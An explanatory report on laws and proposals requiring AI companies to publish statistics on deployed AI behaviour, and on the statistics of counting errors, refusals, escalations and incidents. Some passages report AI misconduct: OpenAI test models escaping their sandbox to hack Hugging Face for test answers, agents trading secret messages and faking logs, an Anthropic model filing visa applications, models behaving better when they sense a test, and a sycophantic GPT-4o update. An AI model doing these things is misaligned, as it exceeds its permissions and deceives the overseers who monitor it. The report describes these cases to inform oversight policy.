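# Public statistics on deployed AI behavior, and whether mandated disclosure changes conduct

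## What is proposed and what AI companies must publish now

Public statistics on deployed AI behavior are figures on what companies' AI systems did in real use, and the proposal is to require companies to publish them in a common format. A company that runs a chatbot, an automated assistant or a system that screens loan applications would count certain events and post the totals each month or quarter, roughly as some hospitals must publish death rates and some restaurants a hygiene grade. Customers, investors, journalists and regulators could then compare companies, and those that came out badly would have a reason to improve their conduct. They would also have a reason to make the figures look better without improving their conduct, and most of the dispute over the proposal is about how much companies would do of each.

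A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer offers a system to users or makes decisions with it. OpenAI is both when somebody uses ChatGPT. When an airline uses an OpenAI model in its booking assistant, OpenAI is the developer and the airline is the deployer. The airline may be the only one to learn that the assistant has been misquoting baggage fees. A rule that binds only developers will therefore leave out much of what happens to customers.

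The proposal covers counts of errors, refusals, escalations and incidents. An error is a wrong output or decision, such as the misquoted baggage fee. In a refusal, the system declines to do what the user asked, as when a parent asks for the dose of a children's painkiller and is told only to see a doctor. In an escalation, the system passes the case to a human or an outside service, as when a bank's chatbot hands a disputed charge to a clerk, or a chatbot shows a crisis line's number to a user who has written about suicide. An incident is a harmful or dangerous event, such as a coding assistant deleting a firm's customer records. Fewer errors and incidents are better, but fewer refusals and escalations are not always better, because a chatbot that never refused a request or referred a user elsewhere would be dangerous.

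### Incident reports, model documents and test scores

Companies already produce many documents about their AI systems, some of which are easily mistaken for public statistics. An incident report, for example, describes one event and usually goes to a regulator, often in confidence. Even many such reports don't give a rate, because nobody has counted the uses in which nothing went wrong. A company that files ten reports may have more accidents than one that files two, or it may only be more diligent about filing.

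Before releasing a model, developers commonly publish a "model card" or "system card" covering its training, known weaknesses and safety tests. The card describes the model before deployers add their own instructions, filters and connections to other software, and before users make requests that nobody foresaw. Test scores are easier to compare because every model gets the same questions. But testers choose those questions, and a model's share of right answers on them may differ from the share that a bank's customers get.

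The main reason to collect figures from real use is that models may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Test scenarios often contain giveaways, such as a company with an invented name, a file of secrets left easy to open, or an unrealistically neat moral dilemma. A model may respond to these cues by acting more carefully than it would with a customer, so its test score may overstate how carefully it behaves in real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model sometimes remarked during safety tests that it seemed to be under test. Customers' requests contain fewer such cues because they aren't staged. However, counts from real use include only behavior that somebody noticed.

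### The chatbot laws

The main duties in force, together with two drafts that would go further, look like this:

| Rule | Who reports | What, and how often | To whom | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (in force; reports from July 2027) | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals, and a description of protocols; yearly | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes, the office posts data |
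| California SB 53, incidents (in force) | Frontier developers | Each critical safety incident; within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymized yearly totals from 2027 |
| California SB 53, internal use (in force) | Large frontier developers | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments; normally every three months | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No |
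| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general models and of high-risk systems | Each serious incident; deadlines vary | EU AI Office or national authorities | No duty to publish |
| White House demand of October 2026 | AI companies | Security incidents involving their models; as they occur | Federal government | Unclear |
| People-First Chatbot Bill, state model (template) | Chatbot providers | Measures that a regulator would choose; monthly | Provider's own website | Yes |
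| People-First Chatbot Act, federal text (bill) | Chatbot providers | Results of monthly risk assessments; at least quarterly | Provider's own website | Yes |

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is the law in force closest to the proposal. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The law's "operators" are deployers in the sense used here.

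The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to respond to a user who expresses suicidal thoughts with a notice that points to a hotline or crisis text line. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many of these notices they issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first figures will cover 2026. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention must then post data from the reports on its website.

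This is only a count of escalations. The law limits the report to the listed items, so it will not include the number of users or conversations needed to calculate a rate. The reporting section also does not specify whether the count covers only Californians or all users, or whether three notices in one conversation count as one or three. If one operator reports ten times as many referrals as another, it may have more users in distress, more users overall, or a detector that reacts to milder language. The same section requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation but does not require them to report the results.

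An earlier version of the bill required operators to report two other numbers, according to a California Legislature analysis: how often they detected suicidal ideation among users, and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. It also required regular audits by an independent third party. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been more revealing, because it measures the system's conduct rather than its users' condition. The enacted report would not show whether an operator that issues thousands of referrals also has a chatbot that raises suicide unprompted.

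California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It replaces the parts of SB 243 that applied to known minors. From July 2027, operators that admit children must assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before release, publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. The yearly referral count appears unchanged, because LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists an amendment to the section on user protections and a new chapter, but no change to the section on reporting.

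Earlier drafts of SB 1119 would have required the state's attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits from January 2028. The official summary of the enacted version, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces beside those of the drafts, includes no such report. The attorney general may request an operator's audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. An earlier version of a parallel bill, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), would have gone further. It would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized, aggregated audit data and let outsiders read incident reports that other people had filed with an operator. Both bills lost provisions for public information before Newsom signed them.

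California's legislators have been more willing to require audits than published counts. Two other laws from the same session, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state-recognized system of AI auditors. California joined Connecticut and Virginia in doing so, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). An audit can reveal more than a statistic, but customers cannot use it to choose between chatbots if they never see the result. Elsewhere, Oregon's legislature considered SB 1546, a bill on AI companions, in its 2026 session, and Colorado passed a chatbot law the same year.

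The most ambitious text on regular publication is *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a template drafted for state legislators on behalf of three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. Each month, every provider of a chatbot, companion or not, would have to assess it for risks of harm and post information about it on the provider's website. The bill defines a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or makes available a chatbot, so developer and deployer would both have to report, perhaps on the same conversations.

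The bill's drafters promote the publication of "key user safety metrics" but name none of them. Each state's attorney general, or another agency, would decide by regulation which measures to use and which categories of information to publish. These might include errors, refusals, escalations and incidents, or none of them. There is a fair argument for leaving this to regulators, since products change faster than statutes, but a state could pass the bill and still need a long rulemaking before any comparable figures were published.

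The federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act*, a bill from Representative Valerie Foushee dated July 9, 2026. It keeps the monthly assessment but relaxes publication to at least once a quarter. It is somewhat more specific about content, requiring providers to assess the risk of certain harms, emotional dependence and compulsive use. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would have a year to write the measures. The instruction to write them cites the paragraph on design features for minors instead of the one on monthly assessments. This is apparently a drafting error, and the Commission's general rulemaking power would probably cover it. Injured users could sue over a failure to assess or publish, for the greater of their actual losses or up to $10,000 per violation.

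### California's SB 53 and the Hugging Face breach

The other large group of duties covers individual incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models with the most computation. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public may also report incidents. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about these incidents, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

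The annual report is nominally a kind of public statistic, but readers will not be able to compare companies because it is not allowed to identify them. The statutory text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also bars the office from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. It requires the office to send the report to the Legislature and the governor. LexBlog notes that the underlying incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

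Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These reports are regular, but they are narrative and confidential. The law firm O'Melveny notes that a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

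How much the state hears depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, and the statute lists four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
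- A model deceives its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to draw out such behavior, and only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts a popular repository of open-source AI tools, announced that an intruder had broken into its systems using more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Some days later, OpenAI said the intruder was a set of its own models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated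 environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's internal computers until they reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials.

The research nonprofit METR later examined the episode. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, around 1,200 AI agents (models working through a task on their own) found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages. About 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

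The state officials who administer SB 53 considered none of this reportable. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody died or was injured, which rules out two of the four kinds of reportable event, and nothing in the published accounts suggests damage anywhere near a billion dollars. The clause on deception is harder to rule out. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving their developer, and OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, which is not obviously the same as eliciting deception of OpenAI. But the clause also requires a materially greater catastrophic risk, and that phrase leaves a developer plenty of room for judgment in deciding whether to file.

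The breach would probably have counted as a safety incident under SB 1047, the bill by state senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, and its list included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. SB 53 mostly requires the harm itself to have occurred. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the breach. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress at the time, so he is not neutral, but SB 1047's wording partly supports him. The Office of Emergency Services responded in a statement to Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

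The state's first annual report could therefore correctly show no critical safety incidents for 2026, the year of the breach. A count of zero would also be weak evidence of compliance, because outsiders can't tell a developer with nothing to report from one that ignores the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

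What the public knows about the breach comes from voluntary disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI. OpenAI set the terms for outside investigators, who could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Later disclosures and press reports revealed further cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and SB 53 did not cover those either, according to Mission Local. KQED points out that the remaining developers' silence does not show that they had no such cases. For now, the known incidents partly reflect which companies are most willing to disclose them or least able to avoid it.

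California's existing privacy law may require a company to announce a break-in if the intruder reached personal data, but the company whose AI models broke in has no matching duty.

OpenAI itself asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are and calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The case does not rest on a missing incident report. Other developers can see from it that a company can be sued over an incident it disclosed, which does not encourage candor.

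SB 53 matters beyond California because other states have copied it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, names New York and Illinois. The study treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and says more work is needed to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. After the summer of 2026, that seems to understate the problem.

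### Incident duties in the EU and Washington

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A destructive break-in that injured no one might count as serious harm to property, depending on how authorities interpret "serious".

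Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They generally have 15 days, or 10 if a person has died and two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Neither article requires providers to tell the public about incidents or publish a running total. A different EU law requires online platforms to publish standardized counts for their content moderation.

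The United States has no federal equivalent. Merken and Scarcella's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) found in mid-September that developers had no broad legal duty to disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. General laws cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But a developer that discovers alarming behavior in its own tests, with no breach and no injured customer, may not have to report it to anyone.

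Members of Congress have introduced bills to close this gap, including the AI Incident Reporting Act. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". The bill would require reports in response to warning signs instead of harm, a change the Hugging Face case supports. It would still produce reports on single events rather than rates.

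The White House has worked mainly through voluntary arrangements. It finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The controls are voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

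On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications during testing, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the department's website. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised any government system. The next day, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration would require AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The White House task force on AI presented this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. According to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. No definition of an incident has been published either, so each company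 must decide whether 20 visa applications count as one incident, 20 or none.

These rules will produce very few figures that outsiders can compare. No rule described here requires a developer or deployer to publish how often its system makes errors or refuses requests. Incident reports go to officials, and the only totals California plans to release will not name the companies. The only count due to be posted on a public website is the number of crisis referrals under SB 243. It covers one type of product, will not appear before July 2027, and will not include the number of users or conversations needed to calculate a rate.

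## How errors, refusals, escalations and incidents are counted and compared

Perhaps the nearest thing yet to the proposed figures came from OpenAI, voluntarily, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often ChatGPT conversations contain signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
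|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI chose the categories, definitions and detector itself, so another company could follow the same steps in good faith and get a quite different number. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

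### From conversations to a percentage

A count starts with a definition of the event. A definition as broad as "a user who talks about suicide" would include a nurse asking about prevention and a student writing about *Hamlet*. OpenAI uses long written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe warning signs and good and bad responses to them. Its suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent. The figure for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The two percentages in that row therefore measure different things, and readers can't use one to check the other.

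Errors are easy to define when answers can be checked against a price list, as with an airline's baggage fees, but a mistake in legal advice may not come to light for months, if ever. Incidents are harder to define. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition covers both events that did harm and "near misses" that could have. If a coding assistant tries to delete a firm's customer records but a missing permission stops it, the attempt counts as an incident only for companies that include near misses.

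A rate also depends on its denominator, which can be messages, conversations, users or tasks. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 50 messages in a week, and 30 of the 50,000 messages mention suicide. The message rate is 0.06%. If one person wrote all 30, the user rate is 0.1%, but if ten people wrote three each, it is 1%. The task is the natural denominator for an AI agent, which may take hundreds of steps to finish one, because errors per step will look tiny even when a large share of tasks go wrong. The period matters too, since a weekly user rate of 0.15% could mean the same people every week or new people each time, and the yearly total would be far higher in the second case.

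Few companies will want to examine every conversation, so they take a sample. For the figures in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI sampled evenly from the text-only conversations of users who let it use their data to improve its models. This is reasonable, but people may be more likely to opt out when they discuss things they wouldn't want a stranger to read. If so, the sample contains too few of the conversations that matter here.

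The next step is to find the events in the sample, usually with a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or an AI grader (a general language model that judges each conversation against the written definition). Either one needs a threshold for how serious a conversation must be before it counts. In an account of how ChatGPT handles users in distress, OpenAI said that when harmful content slipped past its blocks, the usual reason was that a classifier had underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds. This is good for users, but it also changes any statistic that relies on the same classifier, even if the conversations stay the same.

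Humans should check some of an AI grader's verdicts, although they also disagree with one another. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. An AI grader therefore has no settled answer to match for roughly a quarter of the responses, and a company that advertised a grader as 95% accurate on such material would need to explain what it counted as correct.

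The last step is to publish the result with a margin of error. The margin usually covers only random variation in the sample, which is often not the largest source of error.

### How a safer company can report a higher rate

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, missing real cases and flagging harmless ones. If p is the true rate, s the detector's recall (the share of real cases it finds) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags), then

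reported rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first term is the real cases that the detector found and the second is the false alarms. Here are two invented companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate (p) | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| Recall (s) | 60% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate (f) | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Reported rate | 0.140% | 0.195% |

Suppose companies A and B each handle a million conversations. Company A has 1,500 real cases, and its detector finds 900 of them and adds 499 false alarms. Company B has 1,000 real cases, and its detector finds 950 and adds 999 false alarms. If each company publishes the rate at which its detector flags conversations, B's rate is about 40% higher (1,949 flags against 1,399), even though B is safer and has taken more trouble to look.

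The false alarms matter because the real cases are rare. In a footnote, OpenAI compares its detector to a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy will flag 99 sick people and 9,999 healthy people in a population of one million.

Having people review a subsample of the flagged conversations can correct for false alarms, but not for cases the detector missed. The review gives the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that were flagged correctly. Precision would be 64% at company A and 49% at company B. Multiplying each reported rate by its precision gives 0.090% for A and 0.095% for B. B still looks worse even though it is safer, because A's detector missed 600 cases and B's missed 50.

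To measure recall, reviewers must look for missed cases among the conversations the detector did not flag. At company A, about one unflagged conversation in 1,700 is a real case, so a reviewer choosing at random would have to read about 170,000 to find 100. At company B, the reviewer would have to read about two million. Companies can reduce the work by focusing on conversations that scored just below the threshold, or by planting test conversations whose correct labels they already know. Both shortcuts can miss cases that look nothing like those the designers expected.

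With s and f in hand, anyone can turn the formula around:

p = (reported rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

This recovers 0.15% and 0.10% exactly, but only because the inputs in the example are exact. If company A's reviewers estimate the false-alarm rate at 0.10% when it is really 0.05%, an error of five conversations in 10,000, the corrected rate drops by more than half, from 0.15% to 0.067%.

OpenAI's October post explains the trade-off between precision and recall but gives no value for either. Suppose, for illustration, that the detector behind its 0.15% figure for suicidal planning had a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. A third of the reported total would then be false alarms. If the detector also found only half of the real cases, the true rate would be about 0.20%. Without these values, readers can't tell whether the published figure is too high or too low. A rule requiring public statistics should therefore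 also require companies to publish the share of real cases their detector finds, its false-alarm rate, and how they estimated both.

Hospitals have had this problem for years with blood clots after surgery. Those that look harder for clots find more and get worse scores, which is called surveillance bias. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias*, examined Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 American hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least for clots did 32 scans per 1,000 patients, and the quarter that scanned most did 167. Reported clot rates rose step by step with scanning, from 5.0 per 1,000 patients in the lowest quarter to 13.5 in the highest.

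The same study ranked hospitals by size, accreditations and participation in quality programs. The top quarter gave patients the recommended preventive treatment slightly more often than the bottom quarter (95.5% against 93.3%) but reported more clots (6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate would have tended to pick a lower-ranked one.

Some hospitals may instead scan more because their patients have more clots. The 2013 figures adjusted for how sick patients were, but they relied on billing records, which are crude. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, used clinical records and more detailed adjustment. They found that how much a hospital scanned was still the main driver of its clot rate, and they advised against using the measure in public reporting or to set hospitals'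 pay. Neither study assigned hospitals to scan more or less, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in illness.

AI regulators could have every company run its detector on a shared set of conversations with agreed labels and publish its recall and false-alarm rate. Hospital regulators largely lack this option. A detector might do better on the shared set than on a company's own users, who may write in slang or in Tagalog, but the test would at least show when one company's detector has 60% recall and another's has 95%.

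### Small numbers

Even with a perfect detector, a rate measured from a sample depends partly on chance. If company A samples 10,000 conversations and flags 14, its reported rate is 0.14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.23%, which includes company B's 0.195%. With 140 flags in a sample of 100,000, the interval narrows to between 0.12% and 0.17%, and readers can tell the two rates apart.

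Even a count of zero is hard to interpret without the number of conversations. If a bank's chatbot has handled 20,000 conversations in a quarter without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 6,700. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of cases.) A rival with 100 incidents in 20 million conversations has a rate of one in 200,000, well below that upper limit. Yet a table of raw incident counts would rank the bank above the rival.

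OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 handles this better than most company publications. It compares the rates at which two models would break OpenAI's content rules, and uses a standard statistical test to identify changes that are unlikely to be due to chance. Only two changes passed the test: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI set a lenient threshold, which up to one comparison in ten would pass by chance if nothing had changed. It also did not correct for making many comparisons at once, so one of the two changes may well be noise.

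The card also plots how much two measurements of the same rate can differ by chance. By its formula, if each sample contains 20 violations, the higher measured rate will be less than about 1.7 times the lower nine times in ten. With 200 violations in each, the limit is about 1.2. A regulator could use the same method and decline to rank two companies when chance could easily have reversed their order.

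### Easy and hard cases

Companies also differ in their case mix, the blend of easy and hard cases they handle. Take two more invented companies, each running a customer-service assistant for online shops. Company C's assistant makes fewer errors than company D's on easy questions about where an order is, and fewer on hard disputes over refunds:

| | Company C | Company D |
|---|---|---|
| Order questions (easy) | 20 errors in 2,000 (1%) | 160 errors in 8,000 (2%) |
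| Refund disputes (hard) | 800 errors in 8,000 (10%) | 240 errors in 2,000 (12%) |
| All cases | 820 errors in 10,000 (8.2%) | 400 errors in 10,000 (4.0%) |
| Errors expected at average rates | 868 | 352 |
| Observed ÷ expected | 0.94 | 1.14 |

Company C's overall error rate is about double company D's only because C's clients send it mostly refund disputes. If regulators published the raw rates, C could immediately improve its standing by turning those disputes away.

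Risk adjustment is the usual solution. The regulator calculates the average error rate for each kind of case across all companies, here 1.8% for order questions and 10.4% for refund disputes. It then calculates how many errors each company would have made at those rates with its own mix of cases. Company C would have made 868 errors but made 820, a ratio of 0.94. Company D would have made 352 but made 400, a ratio of 1.14. A ratio below 1 is better than average, so this method correctly ranks Company C ahead of Company D.

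The arithmetic is simple, but every case needs a difficulty label. Hospitals can use the ages and diagnoses they already record for other reasons, but there is no agreed way to record how hard a chatbot conversation is, and a company that labels its own cases has an interest in calling them difficult. Each ratio also reflects only the company's actual mix of cases, so company D's 1.14 is weak evidence of how it would handle a surge in refund disputes.

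Regulators can also adjust for too much. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages its users to depend on it. After six months it will have unusually dependent users, and if the regulator adjusts for dependence, the harm will disappear from the statistics. Adjustment should cover only traits that users had before they started using the chatbot. Hospital statistics on blood clots show the opposite error, adjusting for too little. According to *The role of early venous duplex screening*, an indicator that American authorities use to rank and penalize hospitals treats clots coded during a stay as acquired there. But screening before surgery has found clots in 10% of high-risk cancer patients without symptoms, so some hospitals are presumably blamed for clots that patients already had when they were admitted.

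Outside testers can avoid differences in case mix by giving every system the same cases. In August 2026 the research group Transluce published a test of 77 model variants on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. Its ranking doesn't depend on which company attracts the most troubled customers, but simulated users may not behave like real ones.

### Refusals and escalations

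A refusal rate is of little use unless it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100,000 requests, 1,000 of which they should refuse because they are harmful. The first chatbot refuses 900 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. The second refuses 500 harmful requests and 1,400 harmless ones. Both have a refusal rate of 1.9%, but the second lets through five times as many harmful requests (500 against 100) and refuses 400 more harmless ones.

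Two separate figures would show the difference, the share of harmful requests that the chatbot answered and the share of harmless ones that it refused. For both, someone has to judge whether each sampled request warranted a refusal, and people will disagree about many of them. A parent's question about a painkiller dose is easy to judge. A request to explain how a piece of malware works is harder, because a student, a defender or a thief might send the same text.

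OpenAI reports that the safeguards against misuse for hacking on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards create friction for benign users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a less capable model. The total doesn't show whether the additional blocks mostly stopped attackers or mostly inconvenienced security staff. A reporting rule would also have to specify whether a request that is blocked on one model but succeeds on another counts as a refusal, and whether a polite partial answer does.

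Escalation counts, such as California's count of crisis referrals, depend on both how many users need help and how well the system detects them. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users are in crisis this month, and the system detects half of them and shows 500 a crisis line. Next month it shows 800. This could be good news, because the developer improved the detector and it now finds 80% of the same 1,000 people, or bad news, because 1,600 people were in crisis and the detector still finds only half.

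A low count of alerts may mean that the alert system isn't working. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take some hours to start after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. Either way, those accounts would have added nothing to a published count of alerts, and a reader might have found the low number reassuring.

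Escalation rates in customer service are also hard to interpret. If a bank's chatbot hands few disputed charges to a clerk, the chatbot may be excellent, or it may make the clerk hard to reach. It would help to publish the share of escalated cases in which the clerk changed the outcome, and the share of unescalated cases in which the customer came back with the same complaint.

### OpenAI's later figures and changes to the models

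The October 2025 figures would be more useful if readers could follow them over time. OpenAI warned in the same post that future measurements might not be directly comparable, and its later publications mostly measure other things.

Even the claims of improvement in the original post are hard to compare. For mental health conversations, it reports that the new model gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory responses in real use than the August version of GPT-5, but it doesn't give the rate for either model. On a test of deliberately hard conversations, the share of satisfactory responses rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory ones fell by 89%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, an older model. All three figures may be accurate, but a company free to choose its headline can use whichever it prefers.

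Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported early measurements of bad responses in real use. It gave the direction of change but no rates, and said the margins of error were wide. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in the hard test and slightly better in real use, although with low statistical confidence. The addendum also scored the August version of GPT-5 at 69% on emotional reliance, whereas the same model had scored 50% in October, so the test or its grading had presumably changed.

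By July 2026, OpenAI was forecasting how often a new model would break its policies. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and used an automated grader to label the replies. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The forecasts cover what the model writes, so they may include replies that a later filter would block. They also can't be combined into one series with the 0.15% figure from October 2025, because that figure counted users' distress and the forecasts count the system's conduct.

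OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, gave different figures again. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. The second figure is more informative, because an average can hide a small group of very heavy users. 凤凰网 reports that, according to OpenAI, the teenager paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder. OpenAI took this as a sign that the reminders work, but many of those teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway. A fair test would withhold the reminder from some teenagers at random.

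Changes to the product can disrupt comparisons over time as badly as changes to the counting method. In April 2025 OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that public complaints caught a problem the company had not identified beforehand. A quarterly average would have diluted that week's figures with those from about twelve normal weeks.

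In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that affects what users see but that the provider doesn't disclose. The provider may retrain the model, or change only a filter, the standing instructions, or the rules for which model answers which request. They checked the public documentation of nine providers that sell access to their models. All nine give their models dated or numbered names, but only two publish a central list of which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently points to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times.

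None of the nine companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering customers is the one described in its safety documents. That doesn't mean any of them swapped models dishonestly. If a company's error rate halves, though, readers can't tell whether the model improved, the filters got stricter, or the grader changed.

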